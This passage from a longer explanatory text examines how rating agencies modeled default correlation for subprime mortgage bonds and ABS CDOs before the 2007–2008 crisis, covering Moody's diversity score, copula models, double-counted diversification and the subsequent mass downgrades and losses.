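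But securitization may not be the whole reason. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, ran similar tests on loans of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Both standard statistical models and machine-learning methods predicted badly outside the years they were fitted to, even after 2008, when private mortgage securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think such models are unstable because the relationship between the facts known when a loan is made and what later happens to the borrower and to house prices changes over time.

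### What a rising market could not reveal

The analyst Francis Parisi estimated that losses on different mortgage pools had a correlation of only 0.06 between 1995 and 2002, meaning they were nearly unrelated. National house prices did not fall in those years, so the estimate does not reflect how the pools would behave in a national fall, the event most likely to damage them all at once.

A simple example shows how misleading such an estimate can be. Suppose that national prices fall in one year out of 20. Pools from a year of rising prices lose 4% on average, and pools from a year of falling prices lose 20%. Each pool's loss also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The true correlation between the losses of two pools from the same year is then 0.92. In a sample with no year of falling prices, only the independent variation remains, so the measured correlation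 is about zero. If each year is independent of the last, an eight-year sample has a 66% chance of containing no fall.

More loans from the same eight years would not solve this problem. A million loans allow a precise estimate of how credit scores affect default, but they all share one history of national house prices, so the sample size for that common factor is closer to eight than to a million.

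A longer history would have been of limited help. Analysts at one large bank noted in December 2005 that US house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. They knew prices had fallen in some regions, but only during deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a national one. Moody's assumed a lower standard deviation for pools spread over many regions, which made sense if price falls stayed regional. Regional records can show what borrowers do when prices fall, but they provide little evidence of how likely prices are to fall in most regions at once.

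### Did analysts foresee the losses?

Gerardi and colleagues separate these two questions with a simple identity:

> growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to prices × change in prices

They first asked whether someone working at the end of 2004 could have estimated the sensitivity. They fitted a default model to subprime loans from 2000–2004, then gave it the actual house prices, interest rates and unemployment of 2005–2007. The model predicted that 9.3% of loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004, but the real increase was far larger. One weakness was that loan records count a refinanced loan as a success, even if the same borrower defaults on the next one.

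Their second test avoided this by following homeowners instead of loans, using public property records from Massachusetts. The records covered a local crash in which prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. Of the purchases made in 1990, 4.8% ended in foreclosure, compared with less than 1% of those made between 1996 and 2002.

The model did worse when it was fitted to data that included the crash of the early 1990s. Fitted to 1990–2004, it accounted for a third of the foreclosures that subprime buyers of 2005 had suffered by the end of 2007, compared with 63% when it was fitted to 2000–2004 alone. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans before the crash, so the longer record made subprime buyers look safer than they were. Their estimated foreclosure risk was 3.4 times that of other buyers with the longer record and 5.5 times with the shorter one. The shorter record included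 almost no homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth, but the model still gave a plausible estimate of what would happen to them because its mathematical form extended the pattern seen among owners with little equity.

The sensitivity was therefore hard to estimate, but there was evidence of it, including differences between cities. In April 2006 analysts at another bank pointed to Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen by 6% since the loans were made and 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen by 88% and only 2% were behind.

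Gerardi and colleagues read what five large banks had written about subprime securities between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, one bank set out five scenarios for a typical deal. In the worst, which it called a "meltdown", house-price growth was −5% for the life of the deal and the pool lost 17.1% of its principal. Market estimates of the losses on such deals in 2008 were between 17% and 22%. The bank had judged the effect of a price fall well, but it gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for a scenario in which prices grew by 5% and 15% for one in which they grew by 11%.

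S&P made a different mistake, underestimating the losses that a large fall in house prices would cause. In September 2005 it modeled a two-year fall of 30% for half of a mortgage pool and 10% for the other half. The price fall was severe, but S&P also assumed that the economy would avoid a recession and recover strongly in 2008. It calculated a loss of 5.82% and concluded that no bond rated BBB− or higher would default or be downgraded. In May 2006 it ran a harsher version, with a mild recession and no strong recovery, and still projected no downgrades among bonds rated A and few among those rated BBB. Analysts at one of the banks ran the first scenario through their own model and got a loss more than twice as large. They told clients that S&P greatly understated the danger, though they too thought a national price fall unlikely.

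Even a 5% chance of a meltdown was too high for some of the ratings. The AAA bonds in the GSAMP deal would have survived a pool loss of 17.1%, but the BBB bonds probably would not have, even with excess spread. A 5% chance of failure is above Fitch's 3.74% for BBB, so this scenario alone made the bonds riskier than their rating implied. It would also have hit the BBB bonds of many deals at once, and banks were collecting those bonds into CDOs.

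## How were CDOs of mortgage bonds rated?

The pool of an ABS CDO often held more than a hundred bonds, each backed by thousands of mortgages. To rate the CDO, analysts entered the ratings their colleagues had given the bonds into a model of the pool, without examining the mortgages themselves. This practice is called two-step rating.

The model needed three inputs: each bond's default probability, the share of their money that investors would recover after a default, and the correlation between the bonds. Analysts took the default probability from the bond's grade. Recovery depended on the type of bond, and according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's also assumed higher recoveries for higher grades and thicker tranches. If a bond had a grade only from another agency, analysts generally accepted that grade, sometimes after lowering it slightly. Correlation was the hardest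 input to find, and the agencies handled it differently. As with RMBS, a committee set the final rating.

### Moody's diversity score

Moody's first method, the binomial expansion technique, replaced the real pool with a smaller number of equal, independent units. Moody's called that number the diversity score. Witt (2010) explains the method in *Statement of Gary Witt*. He joined Moody's CDO group in 2000 and was one of its managing directors from March 2004 to September 2005.

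Because the units are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability that exactly *k* out of *D* units default:

> Probability of *k* defaults = (number of ways to choose *k* units from *D*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴰ⁻ᵏ

A pool of BBB bonds with a diversity score of 10 is modeled as ten independent units of equal size, each with Fitch's ten-year default probability of 3.74%. Half the pool defaults if five units do. There are 252 ways to choose five units from ten, so the probability of exactly five defaults is 252 × 0.0374⁵ × 0.9626⁵, or 0.0015%. Including six or more defaults raises the total to 0.0016%. With only four units, two defaults are enough, and the probability of losing at least half the pool is about 500 times as high.

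| Diversity score | Defaults that make up at least half the pool | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | Less than one in a billion |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0016% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.006% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8% |

A tranche attached just below half the pool would easily meet Fitch's AAA figure of 0.19% with a score of 7, but not with a score of 4.

For pools of company debt, analysts calculated the score by counting the bonds in each industry. Each extra bond from the same industry added less to the score, and no industry could contribute more than five points. A typical CDO of high-yield bonds scored between 40 and 50.

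For ABS CDOs, Moody's adopted a different calculation in September 2000. It assumed a default correlation between each pair of bonds, then chose the number of independent units that would give the pool's defaults the same mean and standard deviation. For *n* equal bonds with a default correlation of *r*, this gives:

> diversity score = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

According to Witt, Moody's set *r* at 14% for any two subprime mortgage bonds. A pool of 100 such bonds therefore had a score of 6.7, and adding more could not raise it above about 7. Mixing different types of bonds raised the score much more. Moody's assumed a default correlation of only 3% between a prime and a subprime mortgage bond, so a pool with 50 of each scored nearly 11. It assumed zero correlation between mortgage bonds and aircraft leases.

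Witt understood these correlations to be "educated guesses" that came from talking to Moody's specialists in each type of bond. Few structured securities had defaulted, so there was little else to use.

Early ABS CDOs typically scored 16 to 20 because they mixed mortgage bonds with bonds backed by credit cards, leases and other debts. Several of those other sectors suffered heavy losses after 2001, and CDO managers turned to mortgages. The average score of mezzanine ABS CDOs fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

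This trend exposed a weakness in the method. Seven independent units can have the same average and standard deviation of defaults as 100 correlated bonds, but they give too low a probability of extreme losses. Witt developed a "correlated binomial" model that kept the simple formula but allowed the units to be correlated. His August 2004 paper compared it with the older method and the Gaussian copula, using the same default correlations for all three. The correlated binomial and the copula gave similar results, but the older method gave much lower expected losses at the Aaa level, so its ratings were more generous.

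### Three simulation models

By then the other two agencies were using the Gaussian copula. S&P had introduced CDO Evaluator, a 100,000-run simulation, in November 2001, and Fitch had introduced Vector in July 2003. Moody's followed with CDOROM in May 2004 but kept the binomial method for ABS CDOs until it revised its assumptions in June 2005. The table shows the asset correlations the agencies assumed between mortgage bonds of the same type, such as two subprime RMBS.

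| Agency | Correlation between bonds of the same type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| S&P, 2001, according to MacKenzie | 0.3 | Consistency with earlier practice, perhaps with some statistical estimation |
| S&P, according to its former CDO head | 0.4 | Assumption in place of historical data |
| Moody's, 2005 | 0.22, plus 0.1 if issued in the same year | Past rating changes, adjusted by judgment |
| Fitch | 0.3 to 0.55, apparently 0.55 for subprime | Expert judgment |

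Sources disagree about the correlation S&P assumed between mortgage bonds. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Richard Gugliada, who had led S&P's global CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that the correlation was 0.3 for companies and 0.4 for RMBS, and that the crisis had shown the RMBS figure should have been 0.8 or 0.9. MacKenzie, who relied on S&P documents and an interview, gives 0.3 for both. The two accounts may describe different versions of the model, which S&P revised more than once.

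S&P's correlation table was also inconsistent. In March 2006 an investment manager pointed out that version 3 of CDO Evaluator assumed a 5% correlation between two companies in the same region but different local industries, and no correlation if they were in the same local industry. S&P staff had already noticed this and decided to leave it until the next update.

Fitch's 0.55 and S&P's 0.3 are not directly comparable because the agencies' models used the number differently. S&P's CDO Evaluator originally simulated the whole life of a deal in one step. Fitch's Vector simulated each year separately, and as far as MacKenzie could establish, the years were independent. A bad year therefore did not make the next year more likely to be bad, which made very large total losses rarer.

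The size of this effect can be estimated with the large pool of BBB bonds used earlier. The table assumes no recovery after default.

| Method | Tranche above 20% loses money | Tranche above 50% loses money |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-year step, correlation 0.3 | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| One ten-year step, correlation 0.55 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Ten annual steps, correlation 0.55 | About 3% | About 0.2% |

The annual steps remove most of the difference for the lower tranche, though Fitch's method remains stricter for the higher one. Fitch also had little influence by the time the market peaked, because the share of CDOs it rated had fallen from about 65% before 2004 to about 15% in 2006–2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated 85% to 95% of deals.

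### Moody's revision of 2005

Witt had reservations about the copula that Moody's chose over his own model. The normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives extreme events a low probability, and errors are harder to catch in a simulation than in a formula. He still considered the copula an improvement for pools concentrated in mortgages, and he thought the new correlations were based on a more systematic study of data than the old ones.

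Moody's new asset correlation for two subprime bonds issued a year apart was 0.27. The old figure of 14% was a default correlation, so the two are not directly comparable. For BBB bonds with a default probability of 3.74%, a default correlation of 14% corresponds to an asset correlation of about 0.42, which means that Moody's had lowered its assumption on that measure.

Witt warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because what matters is their effect on a tranche's expected loss. A tranche attached at half the pool shows why:

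| Model for subprime BBB bonds | Probability that half the pool defaults |
|---|---|
| Old binomial method, seven units | 0.006% |
| Copula, correlation 0.27 (issued a year apart) | 0.03% |
| Copula, correlation 0.32 (issued in the same year) | 0.08% |
| Copula, correlation 0.42 (equivalent to the old assumption) | 0.3% |

The revision made the method stricter for this tranche, because the copula allowed for more extreme losses than seven independent units did. But the lower correlation offset much of that effect. If Moody's had kept its old correlation assumption in the new model, the tranche would no longer have met Fitch's figure for AAA.

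Moody's also continued to treat different kinds of mortgage bond as almost unrelated. Although prime and subprime bonds both depended on US house prices, the new asset correlation between them was 0.04, which implies a default correlation below 0.01.

Many CDOs received ratings before their managers had bought the whole pool. For these deals, Moody's modeled a set of identical correlated bonds whose features matched the limits in the CDO's contract. After buying the real bonds, the manager had to enter them in Moody's model to check that their correlation stayed within the agreed limit.

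With hindsight, Witt thinks the correlations should have been higher both before and after the revision. But he believes a much higher figure would have been hard to justify in 2005. The historical data did not support one, and the extra interest investors demanded on Aaa tranches of mezzanine ABS CDOs had been falling for two years, which suggested that they saw little danger.

### Where did 0.3 come from?

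Analysts could not estimate the correlation between mortgage bonds from share prices or, before 2007, from the prices of index tranches. Hardly any mortgage bonds had defaulted, so analysts also could not study how past defaults had clustered, as they could for companies.

Moody's looked at its own past upgrades and downgrades, which gave it more data than defaults because they were more common. But all of this data came from its own judgments. If its analysts had been slow to see that a fall in house prices would hurt many bonds at once, their past rating changes would not show that risk.

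Accounts of S&P's method conflict. Francis Parisi wrote that S&P estimated the correlations statistically. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that S&P tried to do this but had too few data for a reliable answer, so it partly relied on consistency with its previous practice. It used a correlation of 0.3 for two bonds backed by the same type of loan, because it already used that figure for two companies in the same industry.

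Before S&P had a simulation model, it handled concentrated pools with a rule called notching. If one industry made up more than 8% of a CDO's pool, S&P lowered the grades of all the debts from that industry before rating the CDO. When S&P built CDO Evaluator, it chose a correlation of 0.3 for companies partly because this gave similar ratings to the old rule. If the interviewee is right, the correlation it assumed between subprime mortgage bonds came in part from an attempt to reproduce a penalty for holding too much debt from one industry.

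The circumstances of 2001 count against the suspicion that S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 so that customers would keep bringing it deals. The suspicion is natural because a higher figure would have hurt the agencies' customers. An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made mezzanine ABS CDOs unprofitable.

At that time, subprime bonds typically made up only 30–40% of an ABS CDO's pool. If the share is 35%, two bonds drawn at random are both subprime about 12% of the time, so the correlation between bonds of different types matters at least as much as the correlation within a type. S&P set the correlation between types at 0.1, compared with zero for companies in different industries. S&P's 0.3 for mortgage bonds was five times Parisi's later estimate of the correlation between losses on mortgage pools, 0.06, and some analysts thought 0.3 was too cautious even for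 companies. Critics of CDO Evaluator objected to the zero between industries, not to the 0.3 for mortgage bonds.

MacKenzie found the closest thing to a warning in the work of the analyst Mark Adelson, who argued in 2003 that the agencies underestimated correlation and ignored its tendency to rise in a downturn. But Adelson's examples of high correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.4, so even he did not single out 0.3 as too low.

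The 0.3 correlation became more important as subprime bonds made up more of the pools. When 75% of a pool is subprime, two bonds drawn at random are both subprime 56% of the time. The model therefore applied 0.3 to more pairs, but nobody had strong evidence that 0.3 was right.

### Diversification counted twice

MacKenzie argues that the deeper problem was the division of work between the RMBS and CDO groups. Each group gave credit for diversification, and neither checked whether the other had already done so.

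A pool of thousands of mortgages averages out the effects of individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce, and the RMBS group took this into account when it rated the bonds. Most of the risk left in a BBB mortgage bond, such as the risk of a national fall in house prices, was therefore shared with other mortgage bonds. But the CDO group treated the bond like a company's debt, which carries many risks specific to that company, and gave the CDO credit for diversification when it held a hundred such bonds.

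The same mistake affected the argument that house prices fell in only some regions at a time. If that had remained true, a nationwide pool of mortgages would have been safer than a local one. But combining many nationwide pools into a CDO would have reduced the risk little further, because each pool already contained loans from across the country.

A simple extension of the one-factor model shows how this affects correlation. Suppose that each mortgage's hidden score depends on a national factor *M*, a factor *Z* that is particular to its pool, such as the lender's standards, and the borrower's individual luck *e*:

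> Mortgage score = √*ρ* · *Y* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *e*, where *Y* = √*a* · *M* + √(1 − *a*) · *Z*

Here *a* is the national share of the risk that the mortgages in a pool have in common. Two mortgages in the same pool have a correlation of *ρ*, and two in different pools have a correlation of *ρ* × *a*. In a large pool the borrowers' luck averages out, so the loss depends only on *Y*, and the BBB bond defaults if *Y* falls below a certain level. The correlation between the *Y*s of two pools is *a*, which is therefore also the asset correlation between their BBB bonds:

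> correlation between bonds = correlation between mortgages in different pools / correlation between mortgages in the same pool

If the correlation between mortgages is 0.35 within a pool and 0.28 between pools, the correlation between the bonds is the ratio of the second number to the first, or 0.8. For the bonds to have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between mortgages in different pools would have to be only 0.105. Correlations of 0.05 and 0.04 also give 0.8, so the bonds can be highly correlated even when the mortgages are not. The ratio would be close to 1 for two pools with similar loans from the same parts of the country.

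The GSAMP deal's AAA bonds could survive pool losses far larger than those that would wipe out its BBB bonds. If every pool like GSAMP's lost 20% in a national slump, the AAA mortgage bonds would survive, but all the BBB bonds would be worthless. A CDO backed only by those BBB bonds would receive nothing, so even its AAA tranche would fail. MacKenzie concludes that if the RMBS group had rated the whole CDO by its own methods, the CDO would probably not have received large AAA tranches.

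### What happened when analysts modeled the mortgages?

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies tried modeling the mortgages directly, out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They told MacKenzie how they did it:

1. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages and looked for the correlation that best matched the usual ratings of RMBS tranches. It was between 0.3 and 0.4.
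2. They simulated losses, distributed them randomly among many RMBS deals, and recorded which BBB tranches defaulted.
3. They used these results to calculate the correlation between each pair of tranches.

The specialists' answer was about 0.8. In the earlier example of a pool of BBB bonds, raising the asset correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the share that could be rated AAA from 59% to 4%. If the specialists' figure was a default correlation, the corresponding asset correlation would be higher than 0.8.

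The specialists were not responsible for rating ABS CDOs at the time, and they knew their method was simple. They never wrote it up, so the evidence for the 0.8 figure is a recollection of an informal exercise. The figure also depends on how they distributed the losses. But Goldman Sachs began to model ABS CDOs in a broadly similar way at about the same time, and its results also seem to have been much more pessimistic than those of the standard method.

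A full model would have taken far more work. A CDO with 100 bonds, each backed by 5,000 loans, depends on half a million mortgages. Analysts would have had to predict the defaults, then calculate the payments to every RMBS tranche, and then those to the CDO. Many CDOs also held tranches of other CDOs, which made the calculation very slow. If the manager later replaced a bond, the analysts would have had to start again.

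Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, argue that investors could not afford such an analysis either. Each repackaging made the securities more complex without increasing the mortgage payments that had to cover the cost of analyzing them. Profits on these investments could be very small. In 2007, Deutsche Bank earned €6 million, or about 0.1%, on €6.3 billion of commitments that supported such investments. Intex software could trace payments through the deals, but a thorough analysis took more skilled work and computing power than the returns could pay for.

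Cost does not fully explain the agencies' choice, though. The unofficial test used one of the simplest models available, and its result still cast doubt on the assumed correlation of 0.3. An agency could have run such a test without modeling every mortgage in every deal.

The agencies did look through to the underlying debts when they rated CDO-squareds, which were backed by tranches of CDOs that held company debt. The same groups rated both layers, and they merged all the underlying debts into one pool before running their simulation. This counted diversification only once and revealed when several of the CDOs held debts of the same company. The ratings were less generous as a result, and CDO-squareds never became nearly as common as ABS CDOs.

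MacKenzie takes this contrast as evidence that the division of work, and not only fees, affected the ratings. The agencies also earned fees on CDO-squareds, yet they used a method that made those deals less profitable to create. But the comparison is imperfect, because merging lists of company debts was much easier than merging hundreds of thousands of mortgages.

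## Why did so many ratings fail at the same time?

US house prices peaked around the start of 2006 and had fallen only about 2% a year later. Subprime borrowers were already in trouble, because many could not refinance once prices stopped rising. By January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, up 68% from a year earlier, according to the Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. By late February, 22 subprime lenders had closed.

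Some people inside and outside the agencies saw what might follow. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a subsidiary separate from the rating business, forecast house-price crashes in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and gave a high probability of a national decline in 2007. Traders could bet on the outcome through the ABX, a set of indices that tracked the price of insurance on subprime mortgage bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that on February 27, 2007, the index for the newest BBB bonds stood at 67, down from a starting value of 100. In June Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of ABS CDO tranches from two failing hedge funds but could sell them for only about 20% of face value.

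The rating analysts moved more slowly. In March 2007 Moody's tested a hypothetical scenario for a CDO backed entirely by subprime mortgage bonds. It assumed that 10% of the bonds defaulted at once and repaid 20 cents on the dollar, while the rest fell four notches (steps on the rating scale). Moody's calculated that it would have to downgrade every tranche, and that every tranche below AAA would fall to junk (below BBB−). In April, however, it forecast that mortgage pools from 2006 would lose 6–8%, and it expected few downgrades among mortgage bonds rated A or higher.

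The mass downgrades began on July 10. The counts below come from the Senate and Commission reports.

| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2007 | S&P | Put 612 subprime mortgage bonds ($7.35 billion) on watch for a downgrade |
| July 10, 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded 399 subprime mortgage bonds and put 32 on watch (about $5.2 billion in all) |
| July 11, 2007 | Moody's | Put 184 CDO tranches (about $5 billion) on watch |
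| July 12, 2007 | S&P | Downgraded 498 of its 612 bonds |
| October 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded more than 270 CDO tranches ($10 billion) |
| December 2007 | Moody's | Downgraded another $14 billion of CDOs and put $105 billion on watch |
| January 30, 2008 | S&P | Downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 subprime mortgage bonds ($270.1 billion) and over 1,900 CDO tranches ($263.9 billion) |

In the first wave, on July 10, Moody's downgraded 399 bonds, which made up only 1.3% of the 2006 bonds backed by first mortgages. All but one had originally been rated Baa or below. National house prices were then about 4% below their peak. As prices fell further, to 15% below the peak by the start of 2008 and 31% below by early 2009, the downgrades spread to higher-rated bonds.

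The changes were also unusually large. In the recession of 2000–2002, the average rating change on a corporate bond was a fall of 1.8 notches. Moody's cut structured securities by an average of 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In April 2007, for example, Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to three tranches of a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. Six months later most of its tranches had junk ratings, and in 2008 the AAA tranches became worthless.

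### Downgrades, defaults and losses

Accounts of the crisis often confuse downgrades, defaults and losses of principal. A downgrade is a change in a rating agency's opinion. A default, which Moody's calls an impairment when it affects principal, is a failure to make a promised payment. A loss of principal is the money that investors never get back. A bond can be severely downgraded and still pay in full, or default over a small shortfall.

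The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed the first two outcomes for securities that Moody's rated in 2006:

| Securities issued in 2006 | Downgraded | Failed to pay promised principal |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa RMBS | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| Baa RMBS | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Aaa ABS CDO tranches | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Baa ABS CDO tranches | Over 90% | Over 90% |

All four groups have similar results in the downgrade column, but the Aaa mortgage bonds did better than the other three in the payment column. There, the Aaa CDO tranches did about as badly as Baa mortgage bonds, which many of the CDOs held.

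By February 2010 the rating agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the subprime mortgage bonds from 2006 that had started at AAA, and 81% of the AAA bonds backed by fixed-rate prime loans from the same year. Losses reach senior tranches last, so a bond could be heading for a loss years before it missed a payment. The low rate of missed payments therefore does not prove that these downgrades were mistaken.

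MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P assumed in CDO Evaluator in June 2006 with what happened to subprime mortgage bonds issued from 2005 to 2007. S&P had derived its assumed rates by scaling corporate default rates.

| S&P grade | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual defaults by July 2009 | Actual divided by assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
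| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The periods do not match exactly, since some of the bonds were less than three years old in July 2009 and others were older. That makes little difference when the errors are this large. The grades ranked the bonds in the right order, but the CDO models used them as default probabilities. With S&P's default rate of 0.488% and a correlation of 0.3, the large-pool formula gives a chance of less than one in two million that more than 56% of BBB bonds would default.

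Only one in a thousand AAA subprime bonds had defaulted by July 2009, whereas Moody's figures show that nearly one in ten Aaa bonds from 2006 failed to pay principal. The two figures use different dates and definitions, and the Moody's figure also includes bonds backed by Alt-A and prime loans, which had less protection against losses. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports that the average AAA bond backed by prime or Alt-A loans was protected against pool losses of only 6%, compared with 23% for AAA bonds backed by subprime loans, which had the riskiest borrowers.

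The usual measure of failure for ABS CDOs is the "event of default", which is different from a missed payment. MacKenzie explains that it typically occurs when downgrades or other losses of value reduce the pool's measured worth below the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. The investors in the most senior tranche then take control and can divert all the cash to themselves or sell the pool. Either choice can leave the other investors with almost nothing. Downgrades of mortgage bonds could therefore trigger an event of default in a CDO before many of those bonds had missed a payment.

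Cordell and colleagues identified 727 publicly traded ABS CDOs, with a total issue of $641 billion, and estimated that final write-downs of principal would reach $420 billion, or 65%. By March 2011, 71% of those write-downs had happened. The rest was a forecast based on the value of the remaining assets. The table shows their results alongside the events of default that MacKenzie reports. Many CDOs divided their AAA layer into a senior and a junior part, and the last two columns give the average write-down for each.

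| Year of issue | CDOs with an event of default | Write-down on all tranches | Senior AAA | Junior AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Not given | 44% | 26% | 71% |
| 2005 | About 30% | 57% | 44% | 83% |
| 2006 | Over 40% (first half), over 70% (second half) | 72% | 67% | 94% |
| 2007 | Over 80% | 84% | 76% | 93% |

### Why AAA mortgage bonds outlasted AAA CDO tranches

In a mezzanine ABS CDO, one built mostly from BBB bonds, the junior AAA tranche had an average attachment point of 25%, slightly higher than the 23% for AAA subprime mortgage bonds. But the mortgage bond's cushion covered losses on the mortgages themselves, while the CDO's covered losses on BBB bonds, which could go from full value to nothing over a very narrow range of mortgage losses.

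Suppose a CDO holds only bonds like GSAMP's BBB tranche, which covered pool losses from 3.90% to 5.15%. Its AAA tranche attaches at 25%, and all the mortgage pools lose the same amount.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB bonds | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche | Loss on the AAA mortgage bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.2% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.5% | 48% | 31% | 0% |
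| 4.8% | 72% | 63% | 0% |
| 5.15% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The CDO's AAA tranche goes from no loss to total loss while mortgage losses rise by less than one percentage point. Excess spread would move this range higher but not widen it much. If some pools did better than others, the CDO's losses would build up more gradually.

A CDO could fail in this way without an extreme housing crash. In early 2007, most forecasts of losses on subprime pools were between 3% and 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculate that losses of 1.5 to 2.5 times those forecasts would make a typical mezzanine CDO worthless if its bonds failed together. Losses had to reach five to eight times the forecasts before AAA subprime mortgage bonds lost any money. Analysts at Lehman Brothers had concluded in 2005 that new BBB bonds risked downgrades if house-price growth slowed to 5% a year.

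The CDOs also shared many of the same bonds. A CDO could take on a bond's risk without owning it by selling insurance on it through a credit default swap, so several CDOs could depend on one bond. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 BBB subprime bonds into the 727 CDOs and found that they appeared 36,901 times, an average of nearly seven times each. Through these swaps, bonds with a face value of $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO assets. Other CDOs also bought 58–74%, by value, of the CDO tranches rated from BBB to AA. When a BBB mortgage bond failed, the loss spread to several CDOs and then to the CDOs that had invested in them.

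The falling prices of these securities may have caused further mortgage defaults. Auditors pressed banks to use the ABX index to value their holdings, and the resulting write-downs helped to shut down subprime lending. Borrowers whose low introductory rates were ending could then no longer refinance. According to MacKenzie, critics of this kind of accounting argue that it made the market's predictions of default partly self-fulfilling, while its defenders reply that it only revealed losses sooner. If the critics are right, the common factor in these pools included both house prices and the collapse of the mortgage market itself.

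### How a small error grows when tranches are pooled again

Coval and colleagues ran a simulation to test how sensitive such structures are to mistakes. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. They divided each pool into three tranches: a junior one for losses up to 6% of the pool, a mezzanine one for losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior one for the rest. They then put the 40 mezzanine tranches, each rated BBB−, into a CDO and divided it at the same two points. The CDO's mezzanine and senior tranches earned AAA ratings.

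Raising the default probability of the original bonds from 5% to 7.5% would lower their rating by only two notches but would cut the CDO's mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, the mezzanine tranche would lose half its expected payoff and its rating would fall below the lowest grade on the scale. The senior tranche would keep its AAA rating at 10% but fall to around B at 12.5%.

In the one-factor model, a modest error in the bonds' default probability becomes a much larger error in the risk of the tranches built on them. When the default probability rises by half, from 5% to 7.5%, the chance that a pool's mezzanine tranche loses money rises about fivefold, from 2.1% to 11%. Of the 40 such tranches in the CDO, the average number that lose money rises from less than one to more than four. The CDO's own mezzanine tranche starts to lose money once losses equal the full value of 2.4 of those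 tranches.

Coval and colleagues say that bonds in the same pool had a "default correlation" of 0.20 in this simulation, but their published results do not fit that description. Recalculating the base case with the one-factor model reproduces those results only if 0.20 is the number that multiplies the common factor *M* in each bond's score. The asset correlation is then 0.20 squared, or 0.04.

| Meaning given to 0.20 | Asset correlation | Junior tranche loses money | Mezzanine tranche loses money |
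|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of *M* | 0.04 | 97.5% | 2.1% |
| Asset correlation | 0.20 | 85% | 9.4% |
| Default correlation | About 0.5 | 56% | 12% |
| *Published results* | | *97.52%* | *2.07%* |

This is an inference from the published numbers, since Coval and colleagues do not describe their correlation this way. If it is right, the simulated bonds were nearly independent, with a true default correlation of about 0.01. The paper's other correlation figures would need the same conversion. For example, the 0.8 at which a middle slice was riskiest would become an asset correlation of 0.64.

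The simulation also understated the CDO's risk by assuming that the 40 pools had nothing in common. If they all share one common factor instead, with the same asset correlation of 0.04 and the same 5% default probability, the CDO's mezzanine tranche loses money about 1.7% of the time, whereas it almost never did in the original simulation. By Fitch's benchmarks, that lowers its rating from AAA to about BBB. A link between bonds too weak to matter much in a single pool becomes important in the CDO because two rounds of pooling remove most of the other risks.

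### Senior tranches as bets against a severe downturn

A rating does not show whether a security is likely to fail in good times or bad, so two securities with the same rating can behave very differently in a portfolio.

Suppose two AAA companies each have a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, which is Fitch's figure for that rating, and the correlation between their assets is 0.3. If one defaults, the chance that the other does too is only about 2%, because strong companies mostly fail for reasons of their own. Two AAA tranches like the one in the earlier BBB example, each cut from its own very large pool, also have a 0.19% chance each of failing. But if both pools depend on the same common factor, whether the tranches fail depends only on that factor, so if one fails, the other always does too.

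Buying bonds from 100 AAA companies protects an investor well against a single failure, but buying 100 of these AAA tranches gives almost no more protection than buying one. Real pools were smaller and differed from each other, so their tranches would not all fail at exactly the same time, but the tranches of the 2006 CDOs nearly did.

Coval and colleagues compare a senior tranche to a contract that pays a fixed sum unless the stock market ends below a certain level. The buyer is in effect selling insurance against a severe downturn. They contrast this with a catastrophe bond, which pays unless a natural disaster such as a hurricane occurs. Hurricanes have little to do with the world economy, so investors can spread that risk across many holdings and accept a modest return for it. They should demand a much higher return on a security with the same rating that fails only when their other investments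 are also doing badly. In separate research, Coval and colleagues found that senior CDO tranches paid far too little extra interest to make up for this risk.

These tranches looked attractive to many buyers because they paid more interest than other AAA securities. Banks and insurers took on much of the senior risk themselves. In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion, of which banks bore at least half and insurers another 20–25%. MacKenzie reports write-downs on ABS CDOs of $34.1 billion at Citigroup, $33.2 billion at the insurer AIG and $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch. In one set of figures he cites, the major institutions together wrote down about two and a half times as much on ABS CDOs as on the mortgage bonds themselves.

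## Was the fault in the correlation figure, the default rates or the Gaussian copula?

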